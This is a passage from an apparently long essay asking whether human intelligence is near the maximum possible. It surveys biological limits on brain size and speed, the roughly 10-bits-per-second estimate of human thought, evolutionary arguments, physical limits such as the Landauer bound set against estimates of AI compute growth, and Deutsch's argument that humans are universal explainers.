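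Delays like these probably matter for intelligence. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and his collaborators studied 29 healthy people and found that those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. The sample was small, but Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School later found a similar link between direct connections and IQ.

Hofman estimated a limit by extending the growth curves of primate brains past human size. As a brain gets larger, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of it. The other parts, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, would keep growing until the whole brain reached about 3,500 cubic centimetres, then shrink. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, there would be no room for anything except cortex. Hofman places the peak of processing power at 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size of the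 human brain.

He also describes two earlier estimates. Prothero and Sundsten calculated in 1984 that the openings through which fibres reach the folds of the cortex would start to shrink once a brain passed 2,800 cubic centimetres. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick modelled the trade-off between connections and signal speed in 1995. They estimated that the best brain size is about twice the present one, and that today's brain falls 20% to 30% short of the best possible processing ability.

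These numbers fit poorly with the phrase "nearly reached the limits". A brain of 3,500 cubic centimetres would be about 2.6 times the size of ours, and ours is three times the size of those of our ancestors whose brains were about as big as a chimpanzee's. If another such increase raised intelligence as much as the last one did, the result would be far more intelligent than any living person.

If today's brain is 20% to 30% below the optimum in Cochrane's model, reaching the optimum would add only about 25% to 43% to its processing ability. But none of these models measures intelligence. Hofman's peak is the size at which the parts outside the cortex stop growing, and he infers from this that larger brains would integrate information less well. Brain volume is also only part of what matters, since even von Neumann did not have a brain twice the normal size.

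A more serious weakness is that the models hold the design of the brain fixed, as Hofman acknowledges. Primate evolution shows how much a change in design can matter. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains get bigger, so doubling brain mass adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, so doubling brain mass roughly doubles their number. Fox notes that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Someone extrapolating only from rodents could therefore have concluded that a human brain was impossible.

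Internal organisation matters too. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* describes the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that the reorganisation of the brain was at least as important in our evolution as its growth. Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve, but he sees no path of gradual improvement within the existing body plan. His judgement is reasonable as a prediction of what evolution is likely to do next, but it is weaker evidence about what neurons could do in some other arrangement.

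### Energy, heat and birth

The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or 15 to 20 watts. In newborns it uses 65%. Meeting the brain's energy needs is a heavy burden for a wild animal. Fox reports that gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees, with 20 to 40 billion neurons each, use about 9% of their calories on their brains and must forage for up to eight hours a day.

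The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes far more of the energy in food available. They began cooking around 1.5 million years ago. She estimates that at about that time the number of neurons rose from perhaps 40 billion in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus*, and later reached 86 billion. The dates are rough and the link is hard to prove, but if she is right, a technology has already raised one biological limit.

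Energy is only a slight constraint on the brain in people who have enough to eat. Running a second brain would take another 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories a day, which is one modest meal. Heat is not much of an obstacle either, because flowing blood cools the brain from within. According to calculations by Cochrane's group, cited by Hofman, heat and energy supply alone are unlikely to limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

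The birth canal is probably the most familiar constraint. Walking upright requires a pelvis of a certain shape, and a baby's head has to fit through it. Fox sets this problem aside because evolution or surgeons could solve it, and caesarean sections already do so in many births. Hofman also doubts that the pelvis sets the limit, since an adult brain could become larger without a radical change in how it develops before and just after birth. People would grow more slowly and reproduce later, which would be a serious disadvantage under natural selection but would not make the brain any less intelligent.

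### Noise in small neurons

If distance is the main problem, smaller neurons packed closer together might solve it, but they would also be noisier. Neurons produce electrical pulses using ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in the cell's surface. The channels are so small that ordinary thermal vibration can open them by accident. A few such errors don't matter when a neuron has many channels, but a thinner axon has room for fewer.

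Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated how thin an axon can be before false signals become unmanageable. Fox reports the limit as a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, at which one channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would be less noisy but would take more energy to open. This noise is the closest of the brain's constraints to a true physical limit, because it follows from temperature and the size of molecules.

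This limit applies to how small an axon can be, however. Laughlin doubts that brain function as a whole has a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects each further improvement to require more resources than the last.

Fox adds an argument from convergence. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth finds that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events share one basic arrangement. Separate lineages may have arrived at the same solution because little room for improvement remains. An earlier version of the article, *The Limits of Intelligence* in Scientific American, also quotes the biologist Heinrich Reichert, who compares evolution to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

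These two points work against each other. If evolution can only modify the parts it has, a common arrangement may be the best those parts allow and still be far from the best possible. Bees, crows and people share the arrangement but differ enormously in what they can do, so it evidently doesn't determine how intelligent an animal is.

### Ten bits per second

Some of the strongest evidence of a human limit comes from behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a paper in the journal *Neuron*, estimates that people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about a thousand. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that in the next second a typist could type any one of roughly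 1,000 different strings of letters.

Zheng and Meister estimate that an expert typist produces about 10 bits per second. An expert types 120 words a minute, which at five letters a word is ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Typists slow down sharply when the text is a random string of letters. They ignored how hard or for exactly how long the typist pressed each key, because such differences don't affect the task.

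Slow fingers are not the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so knowing which one it is in takes 65 bits. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which comes to 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. Other tasks give figures in the same region:

| Task | Bits per second |
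|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average over 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" is therefore a loose approximation, and some entries are several times higher. Zheng and Meister think the figure for speech is too high because it leaves out much of the redundancy in language. But their main point hardly depends on the exact number, since the light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain somehow reduces that flow by a factor of about 100 million.

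The figures came from existing research and competition records. Zheng told Caltech Magazine (*The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*) that she searched the literature because she didn't believe the result herself. Wu, Dufford and colleagues had already estimated a lower rate for a narrower ability in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016). In a laboratory experiment, they varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated that cognitive control, the selection of what reaches conscious attention, handles 3 to 4 bits per second.

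Critics have mostly questioned what the number leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Carl Zimmer of the New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* also accepts that perception and behaviour consistently stay below 50 bits per second, even though Angle, who wrote it, writes for a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in fast connections to the brain.

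Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the method counts choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which face of the cube to turn, and leaves out the muscle control that carries out each choice. People might also have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that never shows up in behaviour, and Jiang considers its size an open question. Zheng and Meister consider the feeling of such a stream an illusion. They think people could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which makes it seem as if they were having all of them at once.

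If the figure is roughly right, it could suggest a ceiling on minds. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, which neural engineering may be unable to bypass. But the same research makes it hard to attribute the limit to neurons. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Noise doesn't explain the gap either, since one fibre of the optic nerve can time an event to within a millisecond.

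The brain does not seem to be short of neurons either. AlexNet, a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, used 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many neurons as there are in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex alone has enough for about 5,000 flies. The brain also has plenty of storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that a century of nonstop learning, plus the whole genome, would take up about 5 gigabytes, while the brain's connections could hold up to 50 terabytes.

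People apparently can't think about several things at once. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all in parallel would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that we inherited this limit from early animals, whose nervous systems steered them towards food. An animal can move in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one such decision at a time. This is a hypothesis, and they say that nobody knows what mechanism in the brain produces the limit. If they are right, human thought is slow because of how the brain evolved and is organised, and a brain with the same neurons arranged differently might think faster.

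The body may also constrain the brain's timing. Brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, but Jiang points out that the main brain rhythms have similar frequencies in all of them. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles determine these frequencies, because the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in every mammal. A mind that didn't have to move muscles wouldn't need to keep to those frequencies.

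The number is also a limited guide to intelligence, because it measures how fast people make choices, not how good the choices are. A typical chess position offers around 30 legal moves, so picking one takes about five bits whether the player is a beginner or the world champion. If both take a minute, they have the same information rate. But the champion picks better moves, and choosing well is most of what people mean by intelligence.

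### Why are people not smarter already?

If greater intelligence would have helped our ancestors, one would expect natural selection to have produced it. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011) that it hasn't because improvements come with trade-offs. They give the example of stimulant drugs, which can help people who have trouble concentrating, but people who already concentrate well may do worse on them because attention can be too narrow as well as too loose. Memory involves a similar trade-off, since forgetting is often useful and people with post-traumatic stress disorder suffer from memories they can't get rid of.

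Hills and Hertwig make a good case against the idea that more of any mental ability is always better. Their argument applies most clearly to increasing one ability in a brain that otherwise stays the same. A brain with a different structure might work best with a different level of that ability, just as a car with better brakes can safely go faster. A disadvantage that kept our ancestors from becoming more intelligent may also have had nothing to do with thinking.

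In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on human enhancement, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argue that anyone who proposes an improvement to human beings should first explain why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of explanation. First, conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. A brain that needs an extra meal a day, for example, is less of a disadvantage now that food is easier to get. Second, the improvement may serve human goals without helping reproduction. Someone who matured at 30 and then transformed physics would probably leave fewer descendants than an ordinary person who matured at 15. Third, evolution may have been unable to reach the better design, because every intermediate step has to work well enough to survive. Metal carries signals far faster than an axon, but no series of small, useful changes leads from axons to copper wire.

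If none of these explanations fits a proposed improvement, the improvement most likely has a hidden drawback. But all three fit at least some of the known constraints on human intelligence, so the fact that people are not more intelligent is weak evidence that nothing could be more intelligent than we are.

### Miles's argument from evolution

James Miles makes the boldest version of the evolutionary case in his 2024 *Philosophy Now* essay, *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He argues that evolution runs into two ceilings, the lower of which comes from group living. Clever animals are good at cheating one another, so their groups have to stay small. Baboon groups usually have no more than a couple of hundred members, and chimpanzee groups rarely more than a hundred. Writing, scholarship and advanced reasoning need large groups with a complex division of labour, so they never develop in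 these small ones. Social insects do form huge colonies, but only through close kinship and fixed behaviour, at the expense of mental flexibility.

Miles regards humans getting past this ceiling as a one-in-a-billion event. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among only eight major transitions in the history of life. Once people could share ideas, culture could hold together groups of thousands and eventually millions. Miles argues that this created the upper ceiling, because culture now determined how people lived, so natural selection had nothing left to act on and could not make them more intelligent. He thinks the same would happen to any other species that made the transition. He concludes that we must be "the smartest beings the universe can get to naturally", and that extraterrestrials would have an average IQ of about 100.

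The argument is attractive because it explains why intelligence might stop at a particular stage without supposing that brains have reached a physical limit. Its weakest step is the claim that culture ends selection for intelligence. Selection continues as long as people with some inherited traits leave more surviving children than people with others, and culture can change which traits those are without eliminating the differences in reproduction.

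Ancient DNA gives some evidence that selection continued. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues (2024) compared the genomes of more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with those of people today. They found that natural selection had favoured combinations of genetic variants now associated with higher scores on intelligence tests and more years of schooling. They caution that these associations come from modern industrial societies, so the variants may have spread for some other reason. The study also covers only one part of the world. Still, its finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection on such traits stopped when culture began.

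Even if the evolution of intelligence had stopped in humans, it could have stopped at a different level in other species. An IQ of 100 is the human average by definition. In Miles's account, a species stays at whatever level of intelligence it had reached when culture took over, and a species of more aggressive or more solitary animals might have needed far greater intelligence to reach that point. We can't tell from our single example at what level the transition would happen in other species.

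Miles argues that natural selection would stop making a species with culture more intelligent. His further claim that intellects much higher than ours "cannot exist in this universe" follows only if natural selection is the sole way to produce a mind. Breeders change animals in directions that natural selection never would. A species with advanced technology, which Miles allows extraterrestrials to have, might alter its own brains or build other kinds of minds. He ends by warning that machines developed by competitive methods could lack compassion. Whether or not he is right, this gives no reason to expect their intelligence to stop at the human level.

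### What a limit on brains would rule out

If the pessimists are right that no brain made of neurons could do much better than the best human one, then no person, whatever their genes and upbringing, will ever be far more intelligent than the most capable people alive. The living-human and possible-human versions of the human-maximum claim then hold, but only among biological minds, and only if neurons on other planets work roughly as ours do.

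The reasons for the limit would not apply to other kinds of mind. Axons are slow because of how they conduct pulses, and ion channels are noisy because they are tiny proteins at body temperature. A brain also has to fit in a head and run on what the blood supplies. Physics limits machines too, but those limits are very different. Zheng and Meister point out that programs playing the video game StarCraft against people have to be slowed down so that the human players can keep up.

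A limit on the size of one brain largely doesn't affect the civilisation version of the question, because civilisation is spread over some eight billion brains. Each new person adds 86 billion neurons without making anyone's axons longer. The bottleneck is then communication between people, who can share ideas only about as fast as they can talk. We can't use a limit on one brain to work out how much such a group could achieve, or whether something else could achieve more.

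If human brains are near a biological limit, it is harder to argue that nothing could be much more intelligent than the best possible human. That person would not be far above people we already know of, so a machine would have less to surpass. If brains still had enormous room for improvement, the best possible human might be so capable that nothing else could do much better.

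## How much room do physics and computation leave above the human brain?

Machines don't have to fit through a birth canal or live on foraged food, but they do need energy, and physics sets a minimum on the energy that certain steps of a computation use. Comparing the brain's energy use with that minimum gives a rough idea of how much more computation the same energy could support. How much intelligence the extra computation would add is harder to estimate, because more computation barely helps with some problems.

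### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The least possible amount is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note on the room for improvement in AI, uses this limit to estimate how efficient computer chips could become:

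1. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing a bit costs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An arithmetical operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8. Intermediate steps erase a few more, which makes about 10.
3. One joule therefore pays for at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Forethought estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, three million times below the limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ per joule. That would make it five times as efficient as the chips, but still 600,000 times below the limit.

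The figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain, and neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computation it would take to match the brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the source of the figure and drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith estimated that a signal crosses each one between once a second and once every ten seconds. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

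| | Operations per joule | How far below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Current chips** | 10¹³ | 3,000,000 times |
| **Brain, at 10¹³ operations a second** | 5 × 10¹¹ | 60,000,000 times |
| **Brain, at 10¹⁵** | 5 × 10¹³ | 600,000 times |
| **Brain, at 10¹⁷** | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,000 times |

If matching the brain took 10²¹ operations per second, a computer would need to perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule to do it on 20 watts. That is slightly more than the limit allows, so there would be no room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency.

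These figures describe the computing power a computer would need to do the brain's work, since the brain doesn't multiply 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and asking how many bricks it would take to build one that does the same job. An estimate that is clearly high enough may be far above the minimum, in which case the brain is less efficient than the table suggests.

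The figure of 10 erasures per operation is also optimistic, because current designs for multiplying numbers erase several hundred bits each time. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal 20-watt computer using those designs could perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, 10,000 times his central figure for the brain. But the Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A "reversible" computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit seems to require.

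### Forethought's estimates

"Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Forethought estimates that it has room to grow by about 12 orders of magnitude from better software, 6 from better chip technology and 5 to 14 from making more chips.

The chip technology figure comes from the Landauer calculation above. Only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude are available with the current kind of chip, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Forethought cites.

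The production figure starts from the electricity that AI chips use, which is 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's supply. That share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, that is a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another 9.

To estimate how much room software has to improve, Forethought compares how much computation people and machines need to learn. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for thirty years). Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, people would be 100,000 times more efficient learners, so software would have at least 5 orders of magnitude left to gain. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more because the brain is not the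 best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they learn from poor material, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

About 5 of those 12 orders of magnitude only bring machines level with people. The other 4 to 10 are the room above the brain, and this estimate is the least well supported in the calculation. The reasons behind it make it likely that a better learner than the brain is possible, but they don't establish whether it would be ten times better or ten billion times better.

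Together, the estimates come to about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls this a rough research note, has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions, and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of AI progress, warns that shortages of power, cooling, networking and data centres may stop growth well before fundamental limits do. Still, even if the Earth-based estimate were ten orders of magnitude too high, 13 would remain.

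### Is the brain already as efficient as a computer can be?

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that practical computers can't get close to the Landauer limit. Cannell estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a computer of its size.

Cannell argues that a switch running at the bare Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, is wrong almost half the time, and that a reliable one needs up to 1 electronvolt, about fifty times as much. He applies this higher figure to wiring, which takes up most of both brains and chips. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must each use that energy to pass a bit to the next. This gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring. Synapses add a similar amount, because each acts as a small multiplier, and a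 precise multiplication with analogue signals takes around 100,000 charged particles. Together the two minimums come to between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the roughly 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Chips run about a million times faster than neurons, but energy use rises with speed. A machine built like a brain and running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. Making the brain smaller would not help much either. A brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 900°C unless cooled.

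The main reply is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil. It answers each part of the energy argument:

- **Reliability.** A switch may need the extra energy to hold a bit securely, but physics doesn't require it to waste that energy. A suitable device could recover most of it when it erased the bit.
- **Precision.** Cannell's analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. A digital one that gives the same precision has a minimum of less than 0.32.
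- **Wiring.** Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

The argument led to a prize contest that drew more than a hundred comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning entries. One contestant, spxtr, calculated that a commercially available 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing less than a hundredth of the energy per bit that Cannell considered the minimum. Another, Steven Byrnes, objected to the tile model because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no part of the wire has to copy a bit from its neighbour. The organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's views but became much more sceptical of them.

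Cannell answered in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, which erase information as they work, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. That narrower claim may be right. A coaxial cable is far too thick to connect neurons or transistors, and he points out that engineers disagree about whether reversible computers will ever be practical. But the narrower claim is about engineering, and future engineers may find new designs.

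Even if Cannell is right about energy, his argument limits what a mind can do with each joule, not how many joules it can use. At the brain's efficiency, a 20-megawatt data centre could do the work of a million brains. Cannell was concerned with how fast AI could improve on ordinary hardware, and he doesn't claim that humans are near the maximum. When a commenter suggested that he thought machines could never be extremely superhuman, he replied that he certainly didn't believe that.

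### What a digital mind gains at equal efficiency

A machine that needed as much energy as a brain for each step of thought would still have several advantages because it is digital. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, lists many of them. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risks, gives a similar list.

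- **Speed.** At a million times human speed, a machine could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. It would need a million times the power during those seconds, but the total energy for the year's thinking would be the same.
- **Size.** A machine can fill a warehouse, and its owners can add memory and processors after it starts work. Its working memory could be vastly larger than a person's.
- **Exact copying.** A copy has everything the original has learned as well as the same program. The owners can also pause it, back it up or move it to a better computer.
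- **Shared learning.** If identical copies have different experiences, a computer can average the changes that those experiences make to their internal settings. Every copy can then benefit from what any of them learned.
- **Editing.** Engineers, or the machine itself, can rewrite the program. Nobody understands present systems well enough to know in detail what to rewrite, so this advantage is still mostly potential.

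Speed, copying and shared learning would let a machine do more of what people do, but they wouldn't by themselves give it thoughts that no person could have, which a quality superintelligence requires. Size and editing might give it such thoughts, because they can change how its mind works.

Fast communication, one of these advantages, may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep models of the world because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can say only a little has to work out what matters and what the listener already knows. A machine that could exchange vast amounts of data might never need to develop compact ideas. Language models seem able to reason with the human abstractions in their training data, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough to solve the problem.

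### Problems that barely yield to more computing

Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches, opens for only one setting and gives no hints about which one. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, twenty have about a million and sixty have about 10¹⁸. Each extra switch doubles the work, so an ordinary computer with a thousand times the power can handle only ten more switches in the same time. If a machine could handle at most 60 switches today, all 23 of Forethought's orders of magnitude would let it handle only about 136.

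Now suppose that each switch clicks softly when it reaches the right position. Anyone who notices the clicks can open the 136-switch lock in at most 136 flips, so noticing them helps more than a 10²³-fold increase in computing power would.

Many practical problems, such as scheduling flights or planning delivery routes, are hard to solve exactly. Computer scientists call the hardest of them NP-hard and know no method that solves every case quickly. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power is ineffective on such problems, but that approximations and rules of thumb often give good results. The theoretical limits also usually concern the worst cases, and the cases that come up in practice can be much easier.

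Some of these limits may be less firm than they seemed. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of one standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of the hypothesis in 2026. If it is false, the time grows more slowly, but it might still grow too fast for large puzzles to be solved in practice.

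Even without such extreme problems, intelligence may rise much more slowly than computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that with simple methods of approximating AIXI, Hutter's theoretical best agent, the computation needed for each equal improvement grows very rapidly. If every tenfold increase in computation raised ability by one equal step, an increase of 23 orders of magnitude would raise it by 23 steps.

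Whether 23 steps is a little or a lot depends on how much difference each step makes to ability. Humans have only two to four times as many neurons as the other great apes, which is well under one step of an order of magnitude. Even if the extra neurons explain only part of the gap in what the species can do, it is hard to assume that a full step makes little difference.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a similar way, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the whole outcome. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely delays the same error by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have this problem if it had imperfect measurements. Human affairs can be even harder to predict,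 because people may react to the prediction.

A third obstacle is that a mind can't always get information by thinking. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 possibilities. If two million explanations are equally likely, no mind, however intelligent, can reliably identify the right one from those answers alone. A more intelligent mind can choose better questions, but it can't get more than one bit of information from each answer.

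Experiments also take time. Genewein and colleagues observe that an AI might propose new biological mechanisms quickly but then have to wait for cells to grow or chemicals to react. If nobody can simulate the human body accurately enough, researchers would have to wait ten years to learn a drug's ten-year effects. A faster mind could run more trials at once and design them better, but its discoveries in such fields might come only somewhat faster than ours.

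These obstacles limit every mind, including human ones, so they don't make the human level the maximum. They do suggest that a far more intelligent mind would outperform humans by much more in some fields than in others. It might finish in an hour work that would take mathematicians centuries, but forecast next month's weather only slightly better than a good meteorologist.

### Where the ceilings lie

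Whether intelligence has an upper limit depends partly on the tasks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. A careful child can learn to play perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. If the child thought a million times faster, the games would be shorter but the play would be no better.

Perfect play exists in chess, since a player could in theory examine every line to its end. But this would take so much computation that real players can keep improving without reaching the limit. Hutter thinks the universe might contain just enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of the board game Go, even though both games are far simpler than the real world.

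The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence also has a maximum, AIXI's score. Hutter points out that small differences can still matter on a bounded scale. A slight lead could decide who survives or controls the most resources, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The maximum can also disappear if we change the scale, for example by measuring the number of tasks between errors instead of the success rate. Hutter finds the bounded scale more natural for chess, but we can't tell from either scale how far humans are from the maximum.

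He considered the possibility that people are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals. Behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once observers understood what the person wanted. He wrote of this possibility, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He doubted it because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he saw no good argument that this progression should end with us.

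Ord separates six places where the growth of machine intelligence might stop. They differ greatly in which minds they would limit.

| Ceiling | Why growth might stop | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence itself** | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict everything | Every mind |
| **Resources** | The Solar System has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy | Minds confined to one region of space |
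| **Kind of hardware** | The best silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows | Machines made from that hardware |
| **Kind of algorithm** | The best neural network may get much less from its computation than another method would | Machines that use that method |
| **Training data** | The available data leave out much that is hard to put into words | Machines that learn from those data |
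| **Starting point** | Flaws in the first AI may stop it from improving any further | Machines descended from that AI |

The training data ceiling has the clearest reason to lie near the human level, because people wrote much of what current AI systems learn from. If machines did stop there, it would show the limits of learning from people, but it wouldn't rule out a better mind. The hardware, algorithm and starting-point ceilings could in principle lie anywhere, including just above or below the human level, but each applies to only one line of development. The resource ceiling is very far above the human level, since a mind powered by a whole star would have about 10²⁵ times the energy of a human brain.

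The limits of intelligence itself vary from task to task. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Even a perfect mind could probably predict the weather on a particular afternoon two years from now little better than anyone can by looking up the seasonal average. At chess, the best people are well below the limit, because machines beat them. Human intelligence could be the maximum in general only if the limits on most important tasks were near our level.

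Physics gives no reason to expect human intelligence to be the maximum. The Landauer limit depends on temperature and a constant of nature, while the size of the brain depended on diet, childbirth and the speed of nerve signals. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both led to the same level of intelligence. A defender of the human maximum could reply that evolution stopped where the benefits of further intelligence no longer outweighed the drawbacks, and that machines will reach the same point of diminishing returns. But the drawbacks that mattered to evolution, such as the need for food and slow childhoods, don't apply to machines, so that point would probably be different for them.

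Genewein and colleagues conclude that machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near ours, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations." That qualification matters because their case rests largely on speed, memory and copying. These are strong reasons to expect a large group of machines to outperform a large group of people, but weaker reasons to expect any single machine to have an insight that no person could follow.

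According to Hutter, if humans were close to the upper limit of intelligence, they could record a society of extremely fast machines, play the recording back in slow motion and understand it. If humans were far below the limit, slowing the recording down would not be enough.

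## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood at all. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but it could never have an idea we couldn't understand. If he is right, people would eventually understand Hutter's slow-motion recording, however clever the machines in it were. His argument is probably the best philosophical defence of a human maximum, because it accepts whatever speed and memory physics allows and still denies that any mind could be superior in kind.

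### The argument from universality

Deutsch takes his model from the theory of computation. Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, counts Deutsch's idea of a universal quantum computer among the lasting contributions to science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it and enough time and storage. Ordinary computers have the same property. An old phone could run any program that a supercomputer can, though it might need far more time and extra memory. Better parts can make a universal machine faster or give it more memory, but they don't let it compute anything new.

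Deutsch thinks something similar is true of minds. His reasoning in the book and in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, goes roughly as follows:

1. A brain is a physical object, and a computer can imitate what any physical object does. When an extraterrestrial or a machine understands something, it is therefore carrying out a computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it could carry out the same computation with enough time and memory.
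3. Other hardware can therefore be better only in speed and memory. People can add both, using paper, computers or perhaps one day additions to the brain.
4. Understanding also requires the right software, a way to invent explanations and find their faults. A mind either has this ability in full or lacks it, and humans have it.
5. Humans can therefore reach any explanation that another mind can reach.

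The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. Apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and he thinks extraterrestrials might understand something beyond it that we can't, because their brains are suited to concepts that ours aren't. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain can only be another computer. It exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. Someone born without the part needed for mathematical insight could gain that insight from such a device.

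This reply concedes a lot, because an idea that a person can understand only with a new brain part is closed to that person without it. If "human" includes a person with any brain part that anyone could ever build, then no mind can surpass humans, but only by definition.

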